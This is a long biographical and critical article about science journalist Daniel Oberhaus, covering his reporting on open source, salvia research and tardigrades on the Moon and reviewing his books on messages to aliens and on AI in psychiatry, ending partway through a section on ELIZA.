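# Daniel Oberhaus: science journalist and author of Extraterrestrial Languages and The Silicon Shrink

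## Science reporting at Motherboard and Wired

Daniel Oberhaus is an American science journalist who has written two books for MIT Press. *Extraterrestrial Languages* (2019) is about messages meant for aliens, and *The Silicon Shrink* (2025) is a critique of artificial intelligence in psychiatry. He was news editor of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, and then a staff writer at Wired. He later founded a brand marketing company for deep tech start-ups, whose products are based on new science or engineering. In a widely known story from August 2019, he reported that an Israeli lander had been carrying thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals famous for their toughness, when it crashed on the Moon.

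By February 2017 Oberhaus was writing about science for Motherboard from Phoenix, Arizona, according to the host's introduction in the public radio show Science Friday's *A Mood Ring for Your Wrist* (2017). He spent a year at Motherboard as a staff writer and also became news editor. *Wired hires Oberhaus as a staff writer* (Roush, 2019), a trade notice published on March 15, 2019, reported his move to Wired. He was to start the following Monday and cover private spaceflight, machine learning, energy and open-source development. By then he had also written for The Atlantic, Slate, The Baffler, Popular Mechanics and Nautilus, and had contributed to a 2018 technical book on networks that tolerate long delays, including interplanetary ones. Nautilus also has an article by him, dated July 2020, on dolphins as a model for alien intelligence.

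Oberhaus was still writing for Wired in October 2020. The science foundation Falling Walls, the think tank New America and the psychedelics magazine DoubleBlind still list him as Wired's space and energy reporter on undated pages that they have not revised. Falling Walls adds that he writes about AI and mental health on his own site, so he had taken up the subject of his second book while still working for Wired.

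### Motherboard

Oberhaus covered a wide range of subjects at Motherboard. His Vice author page lists nine articles from the three weeks up to February 14, 2019, on topics from plasma jets around black holes to a light bulb that leaked Wi-Fi passwords. Six of the nine report on new studies.

The last of them is a long feature, *The Internet Was Built on the Free Labor of Open Source Developers*. Oberhaus examines who pays for open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, use and change. He begins with the Heartbleed bug. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve 2011, the British developer Stephen Henson accepted a small change to OpenSSL, encryption software that ran on the web servers of two-thirds of active sites. The change let attackers intercept data from those sites, and nobody noticed until 2014, when a Google programmer found the flaw. Open-source advocates had long held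 that bugs surface quickly when enough people read the code, but OpenSSL had only a handful of core developers for nearly half a million lines, and only Henson worked full time. Its foundation took in less than $2,000 a year in donations, plus under a million dollars from contracts.

Oberhaus turns for an explanation to Nadia Eghbal, a former venture capitalist who spent a year interviewing hundreds of open-source developers. Eghbal treats open code as a public good, like a road, because its makers cannot keep out people who do not pay. Copying code does not use it up, but the people who maintain it run out of time and patience. The textbook remedies would work badly, since private ownership would end the openness and a public funding agency would slow the work and decide who may take part.

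Oberhaus's interviewees disagree about whether money would solve burnout among volunteer developers. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, co-creator of the web framework Django, blames burnout on lack of money and thinks the big technology companies could end it at little cost. David Hansson, who created the rival framework Ruby on Rails, answers that payment turns a volunteer into a vendor with customers to satisfy. He also denies that there is a general crisis, and says anyone who claims there is one should point to falling contributions or fewer projects. Oberhaus worries that a company that pays for most of a project's development can steer it toward its own products, as Google has with Android, or abandon it. He also looks at a market remedy, the start-up Tidelift, which charges companies a flat fee for support, keeps a share and pays developers according to how many of its customers use their code.

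Oberhaus concludes that the extent of the problem is an open empirical question, but that companies are wrong to rely on overworked and badly paid maintainers. His second point is easier to accept than any claim of a wider crisis, because Heartbleed is a single disaster and the growth in contributors he describes if anything supports Hansson's view. BSSw, a site for developers of scientific software, recommended the feature for its account of the risks of using code without investing in it.

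Three days earlier, Oberhaus had reported on the use of AI in research, in an article about traces of an unknown human ancestor in modern DNA. The researchers had used machine learning to compare eight leading models of human origins. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Study of Human Genome Finds Unknown Human Ancestor*, the analysis pointed to a "ghost population", a group known only from its genetic remains, which interbred with *Homo sapiens* in Asia and Oceania. Newer work makes ghost ancestors in general more believable. According to Scientific American, another team reconstructed family trees for stretches of DNA in 503 present-day genomes and looked for unusually long branches, which mark a population that split off long ago. The team found two ghost ancestors. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one of them supplied about 1 percent of modern genomes through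 interbreeding before the migration out of Africa some 50,000 years ago. The mixing in the 2019 study took place at a different time and place, so the new result does not confirm the ancestor Oberhaus wrote about.

Oberhaus also volunteered for a study he reported on, the first brain-imaging study of *Salvia divinorum*, a Mexican sage that contains the powerful psychedelic salvinorin A. Motherboard published his account of being the study's last volunteer in March 2019, and he returned to the subject for Wired in 2020, once the results were out, in *This Is My Brain on Salvia*. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University gave him two inhaled doses in a scanner over about an hour, one of the drug and one placebo, without telling him which came first. He had taken the drug the day before in a furnished laboratory and felt his self dissolve. In the noisy scanner he saw colored pinwheels and felt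 his body merge with the machine.

In all 12 volunteers, the drug reduced coordination within the default mode network, a set of brain regions that becomes active when attention turns inward. It also increased communication between different parts of the brain. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Story Tip* (2020) lists that finding first. Manoj Doss, who led the study, took the salvia result as evidence against the view, held by some scientists, that disrupting the default mode network is what makes a drug psychedelic. Salvinorin A acts on a different receptor from LSD or psilocybin and feels quite unlike them, yet it disrupts the same network more strongly. Alcohol and cannabis also disrupt it.

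Oberhaus gave Doss's reservations as much space as the finding. The sample was small and nobody repeated the trials. Doss also objected more broadly that researchers look at activity in a scan and pick a mental function to match it, although no activity pattern corresponds to just one mental operation. Much of *The Silicon Shrink* is about a similar step, from measuring the body or behavior to making a claim about the mind.

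Oberhaus had encountered a commercial-looking version of that step well before either salvia article. On Science Friday in February 2017, he explained a wearable device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology meant to detect emotion in conversation, for people with severe social anxiety or Asperger's syndrome. The researchers had 31 undergraduates tell a story while an armband recorded signals such as heart rate and skin temperature and an iPhone recorded their speech. The students then reported whether their story was happy or sad, and the team trained a neural network on those answers. The network classified stories correctly about 83 percent of the time, but it did worse on short passages out of context and could not yet work live. The laboratory's own announcement, MIT CSAIL's *Wearable AI system can detect a conversation's tone*, includes a third category, neutral.

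Oberhaus raised practical objections in the segment. Both people might have to wear the device, which could make a conversation more awkward, and "happy or sad" was a coarse scale. On privacy, he repeated the researchers' assurance that the data stayed on the device. He also mentioned their hope that a bigger data set would allow finer distinctions, but he did not ask whether the students' own reports were a sound standard to train on. Readers of *The Silicon Shrink* will find the segment surprisingly relaxed, since the armband is a small early example of what the book calls digital phenotyping, the inference of a mental state from device data.

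### Rockets and batteries at Wired

At Wired, he wrote about machine learning mostly as an engineering tool. *Massive, AI-Powered Robots Are 3D-Printing Entire Rockets* (2019) describes Relativity Space, a Los Angeles company whose robotic arms build rockets by depositing metal. The company simulates each print before starting it. Sensors record images, sound and conditions around the arms during printing, and software compares the real print with the simulated one to improve the process. Tim Ellis, the company's chief executive, told Oberhaus that this had cut the defect rate significantly.

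Relativity planned to print up to 95 percent of a rocket, finish it in under 60 days and fly the first one in 2021, according to Cool Hunting's *Space-Ready Rockets Made by AI-Powered Robots*, which summarized the feature. The rocket, Terran 1, launched in 2023. It did not reach full thrust, Gizmodo reported in an article on a competitor's printing robot. The schedule in the story was too optimistic, but an engine problem is weak evidence about the quality of the printing software.

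The case for AI was stronger in his October 2020 Wired article on batteries. Testing a lithium-ion cell is slow because researchers must charge and discharge it until it wears out. A group from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute had trained a model on data from cabinets that do this around the clock. The model could predict a cell's working life from hours of data, before the cell began to decline. The group then used AI to search for the best way to charge a cell in ten minutes without ruining it. The search took less than a month, compared with around two years without AI.

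Oberhaus also covered a search for better electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside batteries. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago had simulated 133,000 small organic molecules to train an algorithm for the search, but it had not yet found a new material. The molecules that batteries actually use are larger, and one database of mid-sized candidates contains 166 billion. The article still ends optimistically, which was reasonable because researchers can test a prediction about a battery by running the cell until it fails, whereas the MIT group had to rely on its students' reports of how a story felt.

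### Tardigrades on the Moon

Beresheet was a lander built by the Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL with Israel Aerospace Industries, and it would have been the first private spacecraft to land on the Moon. Its main engine shut down during the descent on April 11, 2019. By the time the engine restarted, mission control had lost contact, as MIT Technology Review's *This is the last image Israel's lunar lander took before it crashed* (2019) recounts. Oberhaus's story, published almost four months later on August 5, reported new information about the lander's cargo.

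Nova Spivack, an American entrepreneur, had put the animals aboard. Spivack runs the Arch Mission Foundation, which aims to store a backup of human knowledge around the solar system. Beresheet carried the foundation's first "lunar library", a stack of 25 thin nickel sheets about the size of a DVD that held 30 million pages. The first four layers held about 60,000 page images readable with an ordinary microscope, including language primers and a key to the rest. A few weeks before handing the library over, Spivack decided to add biological material. His team spread resin between the sheets and embedded hair and blood from 25 people in it, along with some dehydrated tardigrades. They also attached tape sprinkled with a few thousand more tardigrades to the library.

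Oberhaus learned what was on board, how much of it there was, and how it was packed from Spivack, the man responsible and the only person he quoted. Spivack was a good source on the cargo but a weaker one on what had happened to it. His advisers had studied the trajectory and the library's construction, and thought the library had survived whole or in large pieces. Oberhaus wrote that the tardigrades' condition was a matter of guesswork, and that any survivors would stay dormant until somebody took them to a place with an atmosphere and gave them water. Scientists had revived tardigrades after as long as ten years in the dried state. Oberhaus also noted that the rules on contaminating other worlds allow such material to be left on the Moon, where Apollo astronauts left nearly 100 bags of feces.

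The story spread within a day, and outlets varied in how cautiously they reported it. Live Science's *Thousands of Tardigrades Stranded on the Moon After Lunar Lander Crash* reported that nobody knew whether the animals had survived. Smithsonian Magazine wrongly credited Oberhaus with reporting that a colony might be living on the Moon. The Times of Israel joked that Israel had colonized another world, "sort of". On August 9 the introduction to Science Friday's *How 'Moss Piglets' Invaded The Moon* (2019) announced that there was now life there. Universe Today ran the headline *Hardy Tardigrades on Board Israel's Beresheet Lander Probably Survived the Crash*, although the article quotes Spivack saying that the animals could exist on the Moon only in a dormant state. Oberhaus discussed the story in NPR's *Thousands Of Tardigrades Are Stranded On The Moon* (2019), where the transcript has him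 saying that tardigrades have four legs, although they have four pairs.

Other writers raised questions that Oberhaus had not addressed. Physics World reported that the lander had carried the biological samples "unknowingly". Oberhaus had described the late decision to add them but did not say whether Spivack had told the Israelis. A blogger argued in Scientific American's *Tardigrades Were Already on the Moon* that adding more may have been unwise, but that some had probably already arrived naturally.

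Natural delivery of that kind is one version of panspermia, the idea that life travels between worlds, for instance inside rocks thrown up by impacts. Animals would have to survive a very hard landing, and in 2021 Alejandra Traspas and Mark Burchell of the University of Kent published a paper testing whether tardigrades can. They froze the animals, loaded them into projectiles and fired them from a gun at sand. *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts* reports that the tardigrades survived impacts at up to about 0.9 kilometers per second, which produced a shock pressure of 1.14 gigapascals, or roughly 11,000 times air pressure at sea level. Above that limit, the researchers recovered only pieces. Gizmodo reproduced their pictures of an animal that survived a shot at 729 meters per second and a fragment of one fired at 901.

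Applying these results to Beresheet takes some care, because the animals die from shock pressure, which depends on more than speed. A metal body hitting sand produces a higher shock pressure than a block of ice does at the same speed, so the lander could have passed the lethal limit while moving more slowly than the projectiles. But the library sat inside several layers of insulation, which may have reduced the shock, and its tardigrades were dried rather than frozen. Nobody has published a measurement of the pressure they experienced. The experiments still weaken the inference that an intact library means living tardigrades, since a sheet of nickel can survive a shock that tears a tardigrade apart. Survival looks less likely now than it did in August 2019, and Oberhaus's refusal to guess has held up better than most of the headlines. Years after the crash, Learn was still explaining to Discover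 readers, in *Tardigrades May Still Be Living on the Moon After Lunar Lander Crash*, how the animals might have survived that long.

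## Extraterrestrial Languages: how to write to an alien reader

In April 2016, Oberhaus wrote in The Atlantic about Hans Freudenthal, a Dutch mathematician who had invented a language for talking to aliens. Oberhaus recalled in a Freethink interview, *How to talk to aliens*, that the article grew into his first book, *Extraterrestrial Languages*. The book is about how to compose a message that a reader could decode without sharing a language, a body or a history with the sender. It came out on October 22, 2019, while he was at Wired, and Penguin Random House's catalog lists a paperback for May 2024.

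Most scientists interested in alien civilizations work in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and only listen for signals. The book is about METI, or messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, the smaller and more disputed practice of deliberately sending signals to possible civilizations. Chivers (2019) notes in *How to message a Martian* that two humans with no common language can point at a cow and correct each other. But a reply from another star would take decades, so an interstellar message has to contain the key to its own translation.

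### From mirrors to the Arecibo message

In the 19th century, people who wanted to send messages to aliens hoped to reach readers much closer to Earth. The French inventor Charles Cros wanted to build huge mirrors and burn messages into the surface of Mars or Venus. The Austrian astronomer Joseph von Littrow proposed digging trenches in the Sahara, filling them with water and burning kerosene on top. Carl Friedrich Gauss supposedly planned to draw the Pythagorean theorem in Siberia with trees and wheat. Dillon's paperback review, *Extraterrestrial Languages* (2024), dates that plan to 1820, but Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part I* (2026) calls the story dubious and possibly apocryphal. People at the time commonly considered geometry and mathematics the mark of intelligence, and many later message designers agreed.

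Oberhaus opens the book with a failed experiment. In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake listened to two nearby stars from Green Bank, West Virginia, and heard nothing. He then held a small conference there on the future of SETI, and in 1961 he mailed the attendees a test, a string of 551 zeros and ones that he introduced as a hypothetical message from space. Because 551 is 19 times 29, and both numbers are prime, the digits fit only one shape of rectangle. Laid out correctly, they form a crude picture that includes numbers and a human figure.

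Only one recipient replied, Oberhaus writes in *Alien contact*, a Science Focus adaptation of the book. Barney Oliver of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories sent back a binary picture of a martini glass with an olive in it, although he had not even worked out Drake's numerals. Drake then tried a few Nobel laureates, who did no better. One physicist mistook the digits for the quantum numbers of the electrons in an iron atom. Finally, Drake submitted the puzzle to a magazine for amateur codebreakers, and an electrical engineer in Brooklyn deciphered most of it.

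Oberhaus infers that an alien would be unlikely to do better than some of the brightest people on Earth. That inference is too strong, because Nobel laureates are not codebreakers, they may not have tried very hard, and a reader who enjoyed such puzzles did solve most of this one. The physicist's mistaken interpretation of the message as an iron atom is more worrying, because it seemed to fit, and an alien who made a similar mistake would have nobody to correct it.

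Drake reused the design for the Arecibo message, which he sent from the radio telescope at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, on November 16, 1974. He aimed it at M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. He mainly wanted to celebrate an upgrade to the telescope, and M13 happened to be overhead during the ceremony, according to his daughter Nadia Drake in Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*.

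The message has 1,679 bits. That number is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so a reader who has recorded every bit can arrange them in a rectangle in only two ways. The bits form a jumble in 23 rows of 73 but a picture in 73 rows of 23. The picture shows the numbers one to ten, the atomic numbers of the elements in DNA, the double helix, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope. The figure's height is given as 14 wavelengths of the radio signal that carried the message. The wavelength was 12.6 centimeters, according to National Geographic, so the human is about 1.76 meters tall.

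This procedure is already demanding. The reader must receive exactly the right number of bits, because 1,678 bits fit only a rectangle of 2 by 839, while 1,680 fit 19 different rectangles. The reader must also think to factor the total and use the two factors as the sides of a flat shape, which comes easily to humans because they write on paper and watch screens. Then the reader has to perceive the result as a picture. Callimahos, in *Communications Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, assumed that all higher forms of life have sight or an equivalent. Douglas Vakoch, president of the nonprofit METI International, called that a big "if" when Oberhaus interviewed him for Scientific American's *Researchers Made a New Message for Extraterrestrials* (2022). Vakoch added that even aliens who can see might not understand human pictures, because so much culture goes into how people represent objects.

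Finding the layout now looks easier than understanding the pictures. In *Testing SETI Message Designs*, Busch and Reddick (2009) gave a human volunteer one of the later messages made of grid pictures, and she found the right layout by changing the width of her text editor's window. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) describes a score for how far data is structured into parts and wholes. The score identified the correct proportions for the Arecibo message without any information about familiar objects. A blind alien with a computer might therefore find the rectangle without noticing the primes. Neither result makes the alien more likely to recognize the stick figure as an animal.

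### Astraglossa, Lincos and Ella

Other designers tried to teach the reader a language instead of using pictures. The British zoologist Lancelot Hogben presented the first such system, Astraglossa, to the British Interplanetary Society in 1952. He represented numbers with pulses and arithmetical operations with a different kind of signal. A reader might receive two pulses, an unknown signal, three pulses, a second unknown signal and then five pulses. After enough of these sums, the reader should be able to infer that the unknown signals mean "plus" and "equals". Hogben planned to move on from numbers to astronomy, since both sides can see stars.

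Freudenthal's Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, appeared in 1960 and was far more ambitious. It also starts from counting and logic, but Freudenthal wanted it to convey "in principle the whole bulk of our knowledge", including how people behave toward each other. He was a reformer of mathematics teaching who disliked formulas learned without a purpose, so he taught Lincos by example and did not try to formalize it completely. He never published the planned second volume. Oberhaus admires the language but thinks Freudenthal made it unwieldy by trying to imitate the looseness of natural speech. Ordinary verbs are particularly hard to convey. According to CNRS News, a teacher on Earth can walk across the room while naming the action, but a sender would have to encode a video of someone walking and attach a symbol to it, with a high risk of misunderstanding.

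The physicists Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas adapted Lincos for the Cosmic Call messages, which went out to several nearby stars in 1999 and 2003. They drew each character as a small bitmap and used the characters to introduce numerals, then scientific facts about Earth and the other planets.

In 2013 another Dutch scientist, Alexander Ollongren, published a second Lincos, which Oberhaus considers a marked improvement. Ollongren built it on two systems of formal logic. One is the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and all computation consists of substituting one expression into another. The other is the calculus of constructions with induction, which lets a reader prove statements within the system. Ollongren proposed sending a long text in a human language along with a logical description of how its parts relate. Oberhaus argues that aliens could then use the proofs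 to check their interpretation without waiting for a reply from Earth. The proofs would show that they had understood the rules, but they could still attach the word "planet" to the wrong thing.

A computer program could in principle do more, because it could answer questions on the spot. At a Soviet–American conference in Byurakan, Armenia, in 1971, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed sending one. A Soviet delegate, Kuznetsov, had suggested transmitting a drawing of a cat, with the signal's time, frequency and strength as the three coordinates. Minsky preferred to "send the cat itself". A drawing might arrive distorted if the aliens' planet bent signals differently, whereas a computer depends only on how its parts connect. He wanted to send pictures explaining how to build the computer, then software that could learn the aliens' language.

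When Oberhaus wrote, the closest anyone had come to Minsky's plan was sending Ella, a chatbot, in the 2003 Cosmic Call. The senders left out the building instructions, which were the hard part of the plan. Ella had won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate human conversation, and could play blackjack, tell jokes and recite poems. The message is due to reach the star HIP 4872 in 2036. In the extract printed in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* (2019), Oberhaus points out that aliens probably could not run the program, since the senders included no introduction to Visual Basic .NET, the language it was written in. He thinks Ella's collection of English text might be more useful to them.

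### Would aliens share our mathematics?

All these designs start from arithmetic or logic, and Oberhaus spends much of the book on whether an alien would have either. One reason to think it would is mathematical Platonism, the view that mathematics exists independently of any mind, so different species can discover the same truths. Minsky's argument in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) does not depend on Platonism. He argued that every intelligence has limited resources, so it needs symbols for objects, causes and goals, and ways of breaking hard problems into simpler ones. He also argued that a few ideas, including arithmetic, are much simpler than anything else that does the same job, so evolving minds will eventually find them. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) adds that a sender only needs to reach aliens who can build radio or laser transmitters, and that these aliens must think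 enough like humans to build them.

The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez take the opposite view, that the only mathematics people can know comes from human brains and minds. *Would aliens understand lambda calculus* applies this claim to the logic behind Ollongren's Lincos.

Oberhaus takes a position between the two. He borrows Lakoff and Núñez's distinction between grounding metaphors, which come straight from experience, and linking metaphors, which connect one part of mathematics to another. Thinking of addition as combining two piles of stones is a grounding metaphor, and he finds it reasonable to assume that aliens share such ideas. Treating numbers as sets is a linking metaphor. In a passage that the blog Resolute Reader quoted in March 2026, he argues that set theory and symbolic logic are useful human inventions that people have come to mistake for features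 of the universe.

This is a sensible limit, but it fits badly with his praise for Ollongren, whose system consists of symbolic logic. He told Freethink that the new Lincos should be recognizable to aliens who are familiar with digital computation, a much narrower readership than everyone with a radio telescope. Humans were using radio decades before anyone devised the lambda calculus in the 1930s, so a civilization could receive the message without knowing the logic in it.

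Oberhaus follows the linguist Noam Chomsky in treating language as mainly a tool for thinking, with a deep structure innate in humans. He thinks aliens might share this universal grammar, and that conversation with them is "quite unlikely" if they do not. In *Seeking shared ground in space*, a review in *Science*, Ravignani (2019) objects that Chomsky's theory clashes with embodied cognition, the book's main framework for human behavior. In Chomsky's theory, constraints in the brain shape behavior, and Ravignani says the opposite is true in embodied cognition. Ravignani also thinks the theory leads Oberhaus to dismiss animal communication too early. Oberhaus does devote a chapter to it, which includes the American neuroscientist John Lilly's attempts to teach dolphins English. The dolphins learned up to 50 words, but no human deciphered the dolphins' own communication.

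Stephanie Moran's review in Leonardo (2020) makes a related complaint about Oberhaus's use of Minsky. She writes that Minsky himself presented the argument for humanlike aliens as a weak one and defined intelligence by reference to humans. She would have liked Oberhaus to discuss the computer scientist Michael Arbib, who imagined an intelligent eight-armed sea creature and concluded that its body would probably give it quite different concepts, grammar and even mathematics. Arbib's creature is also imaginary, so it cannot settle the matter, but it directly challenges the grounding metaphors. A species that rarely handles separate solid objects might not start with counting. How much aliens would share with human thought is still an open question. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) suggests that only mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be truly universal, while *A Firefly-inspired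 Model for Deciphering the Alien* (2025) looks for ways to recognize signals without human assumptions.

### Whether to transmit

Within days of the Arecibo transmission, Britain's Astronomer Royal, Martin Ryle, wrote to Drake that revealing Earth's position was very hazardous, since any creatures out there might be malevolent or hungry. In his last chapter, Oberhaus discusses this danger, the cost of sending messages, who should speak for Earth, and whether they should tell the truth. He estimates, according to Chivers, that sending a clear signal 100 light-years with a radar dish would take around 0.5 percent of the world's energy production, although cheaper methods exist. He also observes that past messages have left out humanity's failings.

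Oberhaus leans toward sending messages. If everyone listens and nobody broadcasts, he writes, contact will never happen. He also values the messages whether or not anyone transmits them, because each is "like a mirror that reflects the spirit of the age that crafted it", a line quoted in The Space Review's *Extraterrestrial Languages*. In a 2022 article for Scientific American, he gave the supporters' usual answer to Ryle: any aliens able to travel here could already detect life from the chemistry of the atmosphere or from a century of stray radio and television. The argument about stray signals is weak, because a deliberate beam is much easier to notice than leaked television. Drake told his audience in 1974 that Earth was 10 million times brighter than the Sun at the message's frequency. The argument about the atmosphere is harder to dismiss, though atmospheric chemistry would reveal life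 and not necessarily a civilization.

### Reviews

Most reviewers admired the research, but several found the book difficult to read. Ravignani called it engaging and thought it balanced popular and technical science well. Physics World's *More questions than answers* (2020) called it meticulously researched and accessible in tone but warned that undefined terms might disorient readers. The Space Review made a similar complaint about the lambda calculus, which Oberhaus mentions several times but explains properly only in an appendix. Chivers was surprised to learn that Oberhaus was not an academic, but still thought the book worth the effort. Dillon wanted more about music, including why the makers of the Voyager golden records chose the pieces they did.

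Brian Clegg's review for Pop Science Books (2019) was the harshest on the argument. Clegg thought Oberhaus was far too gentle with designers who naively assumed that aliens could, or would bother to, interpret messages that hardly anyone on Earth could decipher. He also objected to a suggestion that abstract art might be universally intelligible because it rejects cultural context, arguing that abstract art depends entirely on interpretation, though he acknowledged that Oberhaus ends up mostly rejecting art as a solution. His charge that Oberhaus was too gentle is only partly fair to a book that opens with Drake's failure, and Moran read the book as gently questioning the designers' assumptions. She was blunter about the designers herself, concluding that if METI really works this way, its practitioners are searching space for other humans.

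## The Silicon Shrink: the case against automating psychiatry

Like his first book, Oberhaus's second is about interpreting signals, in this case data from people's phones that might reveal a mental disorder. At Wired he had watched digital mental health start-ups multiply, and he has written that his sister's suicide prompted him to turn what he saw into a book. He recalled in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 822 transcript* (2025) that large publishers turned the idea down in 2019 because they thought it would interest only academics. MIT Press published *The Silicon Shrink* in February 2025, after ChatGPT had made the subject familiar.

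Oberhaus uses the term psychiatric AI, or PAI, for machine learning and chatbots that detect, diagnose or treat mental disorders. He argues that psychiatry labels disorders by their symptoms because it does not know their causes. Software trained on those labels inherits their faults, and deploying it at scale spreads the faults to people who have never seen a psychiatrist. Because nobody knows which signals matter, the software also has to monitor everything. The publisher's summary of *The Silicon Shrink* (2025) attributes the danger more to "deeply flawed psychiatric models" than to technical shortcomings. In SecureTalk's *AI Therapy* (2025), Oberhaus said that he loves AI and wants it to succeed in psychiatry, but that the field is not ready for it.

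### Diagnosis by checklist

Psychiatrists can't confirm depression with a lab test, as doctors can with flu. *Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Recognizing Mental Disorders* points out that no biomarker, or measurable bodily sign, is good enough to settle the diagnosis. Psychiatrists instead compare the patient's symptoms with the lists in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), American psychiatry's handbook. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5* describes the manual's general approach as "agnostic" about causes.

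Oberhaus traces the checklists to the manual's third edition, published in 1980. Psychoanalysis had shaped the earlier editions, and practicing clinicians barely used them. The editors of the third wanted two psychiatrists who saw the same patient to reach the same diagnosis. That would make a diagnosis reliable but not necessarily valid, since people can agree about a category that corresponds to nothing real, as astrologers do about who is a Libra. Oberhaus thinks the manual failed even to produce agreement, noting that in 2013 the National Institute of Mental Health, a US government research funder, turned away from studies that relied on the manual's categories alone. The checklists survived partly because they suited insurers, who needed repeatable decisions. That repeatability also made them easy to automate, as Drayson's review of *The Silicon Shrink* (2025) explains.

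Politics has shaped the manual too. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) entered the third edition after Vietnam veterans lobbied for it, because they could not get insured treatment for a condition that had no name. Homosexuality was removed after a campaign by gay rights groups. Nobody, Oberhaus remarks, could lobby cancer out of existence. But the lobbying for PTSD does not make the veterans' condition unreal. The case of homosexuality supports his argument better. A program trained on psychiatrists' diagnoses from the 1960s would have labeled gay people as ill, and the more accurate it was by the standards of the time, the more of them it would have labeled.

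He makes the same point by comparing psychiatric diagnosis to recognizing cats. If a program mistakes a dog for a cat, anybody can see the error, and a DNA test could settle a dispute. In psychiatry, he told SecureTalk, "We can't actually define the cat." If a program's output is "depression", psychiatrists might disagree widely about the diagnosis, so nobody can say whether the program was right.

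This is a serious problem for any program whose developers score it against psychiatrists' diagnoses, because a high score then means only that the program agrees with the psychiatrists. It is less serious for a program that predicts an event such as a hospital admission or a suicide attempt, because researchers can check whether the event happened, whatever the DSM calls the patient's condition. They can also test whether patients who use a program get better, which is the evidence Oberhaus asks for. The cat is therefore best taken as an objection to automated diagnosis, not to every use of AI in psychiatry.

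He also says that psychiatry is the only field of medicine in which patients have done worse over recent decades, despite billions of dollars of research. Scientific American's *Astrology, Tarot Cards and Psychotherapy* quotes a milder admission from Thomas Insel, who ran the National Institute of Mental Health: "I don't think we moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery. Insel was describing a lack of improvement rather than a decline, and suicide rates depend on much besides psychiatric treatment. Oberhaus suspects that recorded mental disorder is rising mainly because the definitions have widened. Wider definitions may explain a rise in diagnoses, but they cannot explain a rise in suicides.

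### Counting the combinations

The DSM's rules allow 227 ways to qualify for a diagnosis of depression and more than 600,000 for PTSD, two figures from the book that Kirkus Reviews (2024) highlighted.

*Depression sum-scores don't add up* sets out the manual's nine symptoms of major depression. The two core symptoms are depressed mood and loss of interest or pleasure. The others are changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and recurrent thoughts of death. A diagnosis requires at least five of the nine, including at least one core symptom.

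There are 126 ways to have exactly five symptoms out of nine, 84 ways to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and 1 to have all nine, which makes 256 in total. Someone with neither core symptom would need at least five of the remaining seven, which can happen in 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 ways. Subtracting those leaves 227 combinations that include at least one core symptom.

The rule for PTSD applies only to people who have been through a trauma. It draws on 20 symptoms in four groups, and *Comparison of DSM-5 and proposed ICD-11 criteria for PTSD* gives the minimum for each group:

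| Group | Symptoms listed | Minimum needed | Qualifying combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-experiencing the event | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| Avoidance | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Changes in thought and mood | 7 | 2 | 120 |
| Arousal and reactivity | 6 | 2 | 57 |

Any choice from one group can go with any choice from the others, so the total is 31 × 3 × 120 × 57, or 636,120. *Stellate ganglion block treats posttraumatic stress* gives the same figure, rounded, and 23,442 combinations for panic disorder.

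These counts do show that one label can cover very different patients. Suppose one person has depressed mood, poor appetite, fatigue, guilt and insomnia. Another has lost interest in everything, is agitated, cannot concentrate, thinks often of death and sleeps far too much. Both qualify for a diagnosis of major depression, but the only criterion they share is disturbed sleep, which takes opposite forms. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* notes that two patients with the diagnosis may have no symptom in common.

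But the counts are a poor measure of how vague a diagnosis is. PTSD has about 2,800 times as many combinations as depression mostly because its list of symptoms is longer. Twenty symptoms can be present or absent in 1,048,576 ways, and the PTSD rule accepts about 61 percent of them. Nine symptoms allow 512 ways, and the depression rule accepts about 44 percent. The total also depends on how finely the symptoms are divided. Separating insomnia from oversleeping, and splitting the other compound items, raises the figure for depression to roughly 1,000. *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* cites a sample of 3,703 outpatients who showed 1,030 different profiles on a similarly fine count. Some combinations are also more common than others. In a different sample, of 1,566 outpatients, 170 of the 227 combinations for depression appeared.

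A disorder can be real and have a single cause even if its symptoms combine in many ways. An infection with ten optional symptoms could appear in 1,024 forms and still come from one germ. But the number of combinations does support Oberhaus's concern about software. A program trained to output "depression" has to give the same answer for someone who cannot sleep and someone who cannot get up. *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* proposes predicting each symptom separately, which might be an improvement. Clinicians would then have something more specific to check, although the program would still depend on the DSM's choice of symptoms.

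### ELIZA and PARRY

Oberhaus traces psychiatric AI to the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* presents the program as a tool for studying communication between people and machines. ELIZA's most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects a patient's words back. The program looked for a keyword in what the user typed and turned the surrounding words into a question. A user who mentioned remembering a holiday might read, "Why do you remember the holiday just now?" When the program found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark such as "I see".

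A therapist was a convenient character because therapists can ask about holidays without knowing anything about them. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) stress that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform and much more than this one script. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) even argues that Weizenbaum never intended to make a chatbot.

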